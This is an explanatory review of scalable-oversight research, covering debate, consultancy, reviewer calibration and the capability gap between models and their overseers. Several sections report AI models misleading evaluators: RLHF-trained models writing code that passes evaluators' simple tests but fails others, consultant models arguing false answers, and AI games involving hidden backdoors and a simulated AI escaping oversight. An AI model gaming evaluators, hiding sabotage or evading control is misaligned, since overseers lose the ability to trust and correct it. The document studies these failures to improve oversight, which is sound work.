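Bowman and colleagues were the first to try the design, in the 2022 experiment described earlier, which used exam questions (MMLU) and long stories (QuALITY). They simplified the design in three ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. An answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which made the third step much easier because they could see whether their approach was working.

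Participants developed ways of checking the model. On MMLU they asked for single facts and definitions before asking the whole question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and searched for them in the story. They beat even the model's best results by about ten percentage points on both tasks. (The model did best when it reasoned through each question twenty times and a second model picked the most promising attempt.)

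The experiment began with five people per task, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group because that person, working alone, did better than the model. Excluding them makes sense in a study of non-experts, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

They also combined the answers of the four remaining people by multiplying the probabilities that each had given to each option:

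| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 16 points | 67% | 17 points |
| One person with the model | 75% | 12 points | 77% | 7 points |
| Four people with the model, combined | 78% | 18 points | 86% | 11 points |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | | 93.5% | |

Combining the answers raised accuracy and made calibration worse on both tasks. On MMLU, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but it was right on only 81% of them.

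Multiplying probabilities assumes that the judgements are independent, as does the Bayesian formula described earlier, but all four people had questioned the same model. The shared model is not the only cause, because combining answers also worsened calibration on MMLU, from 6 points to 10, when people worked without the model. Still, a company that has several reviewers check one model's work should not treat their agreement as separate pieces of evidence.

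### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning explained the participants' success, we might expect more messages before right answers than before wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't.

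The evidence for this is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so questioning the model may have helped even though long conversations ended in mistakes more often.

A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could explain the whole result on MMLU. Each question has four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will be right on 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57% of the questions, which is what people scored alone. Now suppose they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, its average for the whole set. They will be right on

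$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 = 75\%$$

of the questions, which is what people scored with the model. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy on that task. Participants there could check the model's quotations against the story, which may account for the other five points.

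This strategy stops working as models improve. It beats the model only on questions where the person knows the answer and the model gets it wrong. If the model's errors are unrelated to what the person knows, such questions make up 0.43 × 0.43 = 18% of the total in the calculation above. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they make up 0.43 × 0.05 = 2%, and if the model correctly answers every question the person can, there are none.

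When the person doesn't know the answer to a question, she accepts the model's answer, so her correction rate on these questions is zero however good or bad the model is. Her confidence in those answers can also be no better than her estimate of how often the model is right. These are the questions we need scalable oversight for.

### Questions that people could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the simple strategy would help little. They asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then gave new probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

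The typical probability people gave to the right answer rose from 52% to 75% after the conversation. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose further, from 53% to 81%. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, which is less often than if they had accepted the model's answer every time (*p* = 0.007).

The rise from 52% to 75% is not evidence of better calibration. The figures come from averaged log-odds, which people who are usually right can improve by exaggerating their confidence. They can improve Lee's "calibration gap" in the same way.

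Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a correction rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also gave the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions it had got right. Not all 72 corrections show skill at supervision, because in 20 of them the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

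### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer:

| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 69% | 73% |
| Final confidence in the model's answer, for someone who began at 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

(The second row converts the average shift in log-odds into a probability.)

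The arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy, and the four-point difference could be due to chance. But people who read them were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001). This is the study's most encouraging result for oversight, although the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The same people had worse Brier scores (*p* = 0.006). Suppose one reviewer always gives the model's answer an 80% chance of being right and another always gives it 60%. If the model is right 75% of the time, their Brier scores are 0.19 and 0.21, so the trusting reviewer does better overall, since lower scores are better. But on the questions the model gets wrong, the trusting reviewer scores 0.64 and the sceptical one 0.36. An average over mostly right answers can therefore penalise the doubt an overseer needs when the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues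 give a similar explanation and say the difference may not appear in other settings.

These Brier scores are also hard to compare with those from other studies. Someone who is right 73% of the time would score 0.27 on the usual scale by claiming certainty every time. The score of 0.376 is higher, probably because it was calculated by adding the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the result.

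### More confident after checking

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in much the same fields as before. Participants gave a probability at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

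After doing the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would become less confident in false claims, on average over many of them (measured in log-odds). Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms some of them may take this as support for the conclusion. For example, an answer about a contract might quote a legal rule correctly but apply it to a case it doesn't cover.

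The effect persisted in the second wave of participants, who received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Confirmation bias may not have been the only cause, because search results on specialised questions can mislead people whatever they believed beforehand. The study also had no randomly assigned control group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Ten extra people worked without seeing GPT-4's answer first. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as the 106 participants in the main study, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer first may have pulled the accuracy of both strong and weak participants towards GPT-4's own 75%. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, an organisation can lose the benefit of its best reviewers by showing them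 the model's verdict first.

Half of the 106 also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not improve their accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might still work.

### Saying what you want

Non-experts also supervise a model when they tell it what to make. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. Their system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses each reply to adjust the later questions, and a model finally writes a full requirements document. The score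 is the share of the user's intended requirements that the document satisfies:

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The largest improvement Zhou and colleagues report, 54%, is for Gemini with the tree rather than ordinary conversation. But Gemini did better with no conversation than with ordinary conversation, and the tree's improvement over no conversation is 19%.

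In these tests, an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user and had the full list of intended requirements. Another AI model did the grading. One real non-expert also tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the questions went on, but this is thin evidence about people.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask the questions. Rewarding it for getting fewer "don't care" replies raised the score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward from an evaluator who knew the intended requirements raised it to 0.559. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the kind of informed evaluator that sandwiching excludes until the end.

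The task is also easier than judging whether a claim is true, because users are the authority on what they want. Zhou and colleagues did not measure confidence, but they could test calibration by asking real users how likely each part of the finished document was to match their wishes, then checking the document with them line by line. A "don't know" reply is already useful, because it marks a decision the user did not really supervise.

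### Debate and consultancy

When one model explains its answer, nobody is assigned to point out what it left out. Debate adds an opponent to do this, and a judge who knows less than either debater decides between them. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, argued that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, training models to win debates would teach them to tell the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, since a model trained on approval may learn to argue for whatever people will accept.

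Three studies have compared the two methods with human judges:

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Judges' calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% | ECE of 0.11 after debate |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | ECE of 0.16 after debate |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% | Better after debate |
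| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy, 0.231 after debate |

The first two studies used questions about stories from QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the stories, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Michael and colleagues recruited most of their human debaters from a university debating team. The GPT-4 Turbo debaters in the 2024 study wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Judges in that study were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time after a debate. People who read the story in an earlier study scored 89%.

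In Michael and colleagues' experiments, debate made no clear difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving people as an adviser or arguing as a debater. The causes of the judges' mistakes with human speakers fit this explanation. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancy, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilled adviser would be better at this. In 46% of the mistakes after debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and a more skilled debater would miss fewer.

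The 2024 study tested this idea with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Extra skill helped a debater more when it was arguing for the right answer.

Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when they felt most sure. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, most of all when their confidence was above 80%. A manager is least likely to send these high-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer.

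Stated confidence was still useful for choosing between verdicts. In the 2024 study, when the researchers discarded every verdict below a given confidence level, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every level they chose.

The judges could have answered most of the story questions if they had been allowed to read the text, and a genuine quotation gave them part of it. The engineer already has the full ninety-page report but lacks the training to interpret it, and a quotation will not give her that training.

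### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects that consultancy is too easy for debate to beat. A debate judge always hears the case for the right answer, while a consultancy judge hears it only half the time, so debate could win even if the debaters never exposed a lie.

The results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Their judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% of those where it argued for the wrong one. In 140 sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer heard an adviser argue against it, and about half of the time the judge gave it up. Suppose the adviser had been right 75% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way. They would have been right in

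$$0.75 \times 0.84 + 0.25 \times 0.37 = 72\%$$

of the sessions, slightly more than the 70% after debate. Real judges might react differently to an adviser they knew to be usually right, but the calculation suggests that debate's ten-point lead depends on having an adviser that is wrong half the time.

Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

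Accuracy after open consultancy has its own weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a judge who believes whatever the model says. Because current models usually argue for the right answer when they can choose, this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight. They propose scoring a method by how much better the model does when it tells the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and $p_\bot$ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

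$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone. The experiment had no human judges, so it is useful here mainly for the measure.

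The agent score difference does not measure calibration, because exaggerated confidence can raise it too. Researchers who use it to compare methods would still need the ECE or the Brier score.

### Does any method improve both accuracy and calibration?

Debate has the best record so far. In two studies with human judges, it improved both accuracy and calibration compared with consultancy. This is an advantage if the alternative is a single adviser that is as likely to mislead as to inform, but the studies don't show that debate would help someone oversee a model that is usually right. With GPT-4 as the debater in 2023, debate did not improve accuracy.

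The other methods have mixed results. Chatting with a model improved accuracy and calibration on long stories but made calibration worse on exam questions. Arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but worsened their Brier scores overall. Online research left people more confident in wrong answers.

So no method has reliably improved both. The models in the studies that measured people's confidence, from a 2022 chat model to GPT-4o, are far weaker than today's best. A stronger model would be right more often, so any method would have a harder time beating simple acceptance of its answers. It might also argue more convincingly when it was wrong.

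## Does oversight get worse as models outgrow their evaluators?

Oversight can get worse as models outgrow their evaluators, and there are three claims about how. People might catch a smaller share of the model's errors, their overrides might be right less often, or their confidence might fail to adjust. Only the claim about overrides is established, and only as arithmetic, because it follows whenever a reviewer carries on as before while the model's accuracy rises. The best human evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors comes from models trained to win approval, not from models becoming more capable. The claim about confidence is plausible but almost untested.

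### A better model and an unchanged reviewer

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the reviewer's correction rate and $f$ her harmful override rate. On two-option questions, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the chance that an override is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{(1-a)\,c}{(1-a)\,c + a f}$$

The numerator is the share of all answers she corrects, and $af$ is the share she spoils. For the reviewer in the earlier example, the formula gives 55%, which matches her 55 correct overrides out of 100.

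Now take a better reviewer, who corrects half of a model's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. The table shows what happens when she reviews 10,000 answers from each of three models:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Overrides that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 71% | 88% | 86.0% |
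| 95% | 250 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 34% | 97% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 50 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 9% | 99% | 94.6% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but the better models give her fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. A medical test for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms for the same reason. Campagner and colleagues' proof implies that her review improves on the model only when more than half of her overrides are right. Here, that requires the model's accuracy to be below $c/(c+f)$, or 91%.

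Suppose she was perfectly calibrated with the first model, stating 71% confidence when she overrode and 88% when she accepted. If she keeps stating those figures with the 99% model, she is 62 points overconfident in her overrides and 11 points underconfident in the answers she accepts. She accepts most answers, so her average confidence is about 7 points too low. A manager who saw only the average might tell her to be more confident, which would make her even more overconfident in her overrides.

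This result assumes that her two rates and her stated confidence stay the same and that the model becomes more accurate on the work she reviews. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot and her correction rate falls to 25%, only 21% of her overrides of the 95%-accurate model would be right. With more than two options, some overrides would replace one wrong answer with another, which would lower these figures further.

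### What happens if the reviewer adapts

A sensible reviewer would override a better model less often, so she would catch a smaller share of its errors. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, can be used to estimate how much smaller. It assumes that she overrides an answer when her suspicion of it passes a threshold. Wrong answers seem more suspicious to her on average, and the size of that difference measures her skill. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a reviewer who corrects 50% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers has a skill of 1.64 standard deviations.

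She can't easily change her skill, but she can move her threshold. These are the rates that would give the highest pair accuracy with each model:

| Model's accuracy | Correction rate | Harmful override rate | Overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 4.8% | 72% |
| 95% | 17% | 0.45% | 66% |
| 99% | 2% | 0.015% | 62% |

Her original threshold was almost ideal for the 80% model. If she adapts it to the 99% model, most of her overrides are still right, but she lets 98% of the errors through. So a reviewer with fixed skill can keep most overrides right only by missing more of the errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that accepting the AI's advice more readily improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

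Accuracy is a poor goal, though, if a missed error does much more harm than a needless challenge. With her original threshold, the reviewer challenges 545 of the 99% model's 10,000 answers, including half of the wrong ones. Only 9% of her challenges are right, but they are still useful if each one triggers a second check instead of replacing the answer. The organisation then rechecks about 5% of the work and has a chance to fix half of the errors.

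Finding errors and improving answers are also different skills for AI reviewers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own work detected the most errors but did not improve final accuracy. A cheaper reviewer from a different model family produced the largest gain and made no observed damaging changes.

### Training a model to win approval

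Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so it can reward answers that only look good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two small models. One answered questions about the long stories in QuALITY and argued for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

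For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. The figures show the change from before training to after it:

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
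| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to harder questions. The rise is direct evidence that people can start to miss a larger share of a model's errors.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The faulty programs also became harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before and still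 made more mistakes.

This reward targeted a known weakness in the evaluators' checking. A reward based on thorough review might have done less damage, but the imitation was realistic because it predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Accuracy then rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less. A more accurate model is therefore not necessarily better at misleading people, and what developers reward may matter more than the model's capability.

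### Stronger models, same judges

Keeping the reviewers the same and changing only the model isolates the effect of capability. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI judges. Three AI models judged answers from seven others, with explanations, on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The score averages the success rates for four groups of answers, divided by whether the answer was right and whether the judges had assessed it correctly without the explanation. Accepting every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the answering model is.

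On all five sets, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because the judges missed more of these models' errors. Training on human preferences had a similar effect on one small model's answers to school mathematics problems. Before this training, when the judges saw the explanations, they rejected 72% of the wrong answers they accepted without them. After the training, they rejected 60%.

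Stronger models probably make their remaining errors on harder questions, which any judge would find harder to check. The comparison between models can't separate this effect from that of more persuasive explanations. Both would make errors harder for an overseer to catch, but they need different remedies. There may also be few errors to study, because each set had 200 questions, and a model that is right 95% of the time gives only ten wrong answers.

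Zhu and colleagues checked their AI judges against 19 students on 40 mathematics problems and found moderate agreement. The explanations didn't help the students, who were right 83.6% of the time without them and 80.9% with them. The agreement supports using AI judges as a rough substitute for human judges on mathematics, but the students did not judge the full range of models.

Rewording the explanations to express the model's uncertainty hardly helped the AI judges, although similar rewording had helped people in the study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues. Giving the judges new information helped more. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the answer with the model's other attempts and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim. Using a stronger model is less useful for overseeing the strongest model available, because no stronger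 model can check its claims.

Human judges face a comparable problem with AI-generated images. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people tried to tell real photographs of legal evidence from synthetic ones. They flagged 93.0% of the synthetic images from one generator but only 48.5% of those from another, Gemini-3-Pro. They also rejected more than 27.5% of the real images in every category, so some of their correct detections probably came from general suspicion. Image generators are designed to produce realistic images, however, so this is only an analogy for errors in an AI's reasoning.

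### AI overseers and the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the model and its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect in four games between AI systems, one trying to defeat oversight and the other acting as overseer. The paper used Elo ratings, which predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players' scores. Its measure of general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies. A gap of 400 points there predicts that people will prefer the higher-rated model's reply about 91% of the time.

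They fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, then estimated how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 points. The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, if that would help:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Effect of a stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% | Little change |
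| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy | 13.5% | Better at staying hidden |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a sabotaged program | 10.0% | More working backdoors, but no better hidden |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Little change |

These success rates are low, and the 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing. But they don't show that a fixed overseer always does worse as the model improves. In Debate and Wargames, the outcome depended on the overseer's ability, and stronger opponents played about as well as weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, while overseers were about as likely to detect a working backdoor from a stronger model as from a weaker one. Mafia is the clearest case of a stronger model becoming harder to catch, but even there overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents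 did.

No people acted as overseers, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. A weak AI judge may also fail differently from a person, who could be much better than the judge at some parts of a task and worse at others.

### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

If people can't keep up, they may rely more on AI checkers. Those checkers are less useful if they make the same mistakes as the model. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure of agreement beyond this chance level:

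$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A model checking the other would therefore make 55% of the other's errors itself, rather than 10%. Goel and colleagues' version of $\kappa$ also uses the models' probabilities and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

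In a study of 130 models, mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, even those from different developers. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites later work by Kim and colleagues that also found highly correlated errors among larger, more accurate models.

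Goel and colleagues measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and their results are correlations. Other evidence suggests that AI checkers can still help. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of 100 errors planted by a person, while the best one alone caught 71, so the models missed partly different errors. But models may overlap more in what they miss when the errors are their own.

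A checker doesn't have to be stronger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a second model could separate a first model's right answers from its wrong ones. On MMLU exam questions, success was unrelated to how much stronger the second model was, and pairs of same-sized models from different families did best. On trivia questions, where the checker needs to know the fact itself, a stronger checker helped.

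### When checking is easier than producing

Some work is easy to check no matter how hard it was to produce. For example, finding two factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. A reviewer needs far less ability to check such an answer than to find it.

Long proofs are harder for people to read, but software can check that every step follows from the rules if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

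In the override formula, a sound proof checker has a correction rate of almost 100% and a harmful override rate of almost zero, so its rejections stay reliable however rarely the model makes mistakes. The model's persuasiveness doesn't matter either, because the program ignores the explanation and checks only the formal steps.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would pass. This is usually manageable in mathematics, where even a theorem with a very long proof can have a short statement, but nobody can state "this model is safe to release" as a theorem. The engineer reviewing the ninety-page report could use software to check its calculations, but would still have to judge whether the experiments measured the right thing.

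### More work and less time

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to still complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

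Longer tasks complicate the argument about overrides. By definition, a model fails half of the tasks at the limit of its ability. If our reviewer kept her correction rate of 50% and harmful override rate of 5% on such tasks, 91% of her overrides would be right. If people give better models harder tasks, then, errors may stay common and the second problem may not arise. The first problem becomes more likely, because the reviewer might have an hour to check work that would have taken an expert three days.

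A reviewer's correction rate can also fall because there is more work to review, even if the errors are no harder to spot. Suppose she has time to examine two reports a day and finds half of the errors in them. If agents produce ten reports a day, she catches 10% of all errors, and if they produce twenty, she catches 5%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work, making results harder to understand, or leaving fewer researchers with detailed knowledge of the systems. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs, developers can monitor them continuously, and researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on review. The paper proposes ways to measure the gap, such as tracking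 how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects under different levels of review, but it reports no measurements.

Reviewers may also check less carefully as they work with better AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests for approval lead people to stop paying close attention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their coding experiment, and one described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is a reasonable way to save time if the system is reliable, but it lowers the correction rate.

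Human skill at catching errors may fade without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human experts. In its example, switching from the least to the most informative checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. The organisation then sees no need for routine practice, and when the better checker first fails, people detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% with the weaker checker. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about costs and how fast skills decay.

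The closest real evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan. After doctors began using AI, the share of their colonoscopies without AI in which they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, that the study had only 19 doctors, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made the doctors less skilled, but it is still a reason to test reviewers regularly without AI.

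### Does confidence keep up?

Telling people how accurate a model is may not be enough to make them override it sensibly. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. When the experiment made them more concerned about their image, they followed 4.5 percentage points fewer recommendations, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. That is about six fewer right answers for every ten extra rejections, which implies that the answers they gave instead were right about 25% of the time. The study didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people would have adjusted to a better one.

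Wen and colleagues recorded evaluators' confidence before and after the model learned to win their approval. After training, evaluators more often reported 100% confidence in its wrong answers about stories and 75% confidence in its wrong programs. But these results cover only wrong outputs, so they can't establish calibration on their own, and the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

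When Wen and colleagues trained the programming model on true correctness instead, evaluators became both more confident and better calibrated. Human calibration can therefore improve along with a model, at least when training rewards correct answers rather than answers that only look correct. This finding comes from a follow-up with 160 questions and relies on the same imperfect confidence ratings.

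## Is pair calibration fit to serve as a safety measure?

Pair calibration is fit to serve as one safety measure among several. It is suited to unintentional mistakes in work whose quality someone can eventually determine. It is weak evidence about rare disasters or deliberate deception by a model, and it cannot show on its own that a reviewer is catching errors.

### Why approvals need a track record

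The strongest argument for the measure is that organisations act on approvals, so they should know how reliable those approvals are. Suppose a release depends on 20 approvals, each given at 95% confidence. If the reviewers are calibrated, the organisation should expect one approval to be wrong and can plan for that. If such approvals are right only 80% of the time, it should expect four to be wrong. Without a record of how past approvals turned out, it can't tell which situation it is in.

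A manager needs to know how far to trust an approval given at 95% confidence and how far to trust one given at 70%. Testing the model alone does not show this. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model was perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer's approvals were about 12 points too confident. The pair's overall accuracy does not show it either, because it is a single figure for all confidence levels.

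### Calibrated but uninformative

As the earlier comparison of reviewers showed, a pair can be perfectly calibrated without catching any errors. If 97% of reports are sound, the pair can do this by approving every report at 97% confidence without reading any.

A manager who sees the 97% at least learns how much risk she is taking, and can refuse to rely on the approvals if a 3% chance of error is too high. She also needs the correction rate to find out whether the review works.

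Incentives can make the problem worse. Reviewers rewarded for a low ECE can learn the team's average accuracy and state it as their confidence every time. An organisation should reward a good Brier score instead, because that score also improves when reviewers are more confident in sound work than in faulty work.

### Rare, severe failures

Good average calibration can hide poor calibration on the cases where mistakes matter most. For example, a reviewer could be right on 950 of 1,000 approvals given at 95% confidence, but on only 10 of the 20 that involve actions that could cause severe harm.

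An experiment with nurses shows how much an average can conceal. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, used a method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform alongside an AI system when its output is good, mediocre and poor. As AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, under four conditions:

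- no AI;
- an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data;
- both the estimate and the annotations.

People did well if they were more concerned about the patients who had emergencies than about the others. When the AI's estimates were most accurate, people did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A loss of more than 100% suggests that people were, on average, more concerned about the patients who didn't have emergencies. Adding annotations to the estimates made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

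Nurses and the AI seemed to have complementary strengths, since nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with. But the AI's misleading estimates led nurses to misjudge even those cases. Follow-up analyses suggested that nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

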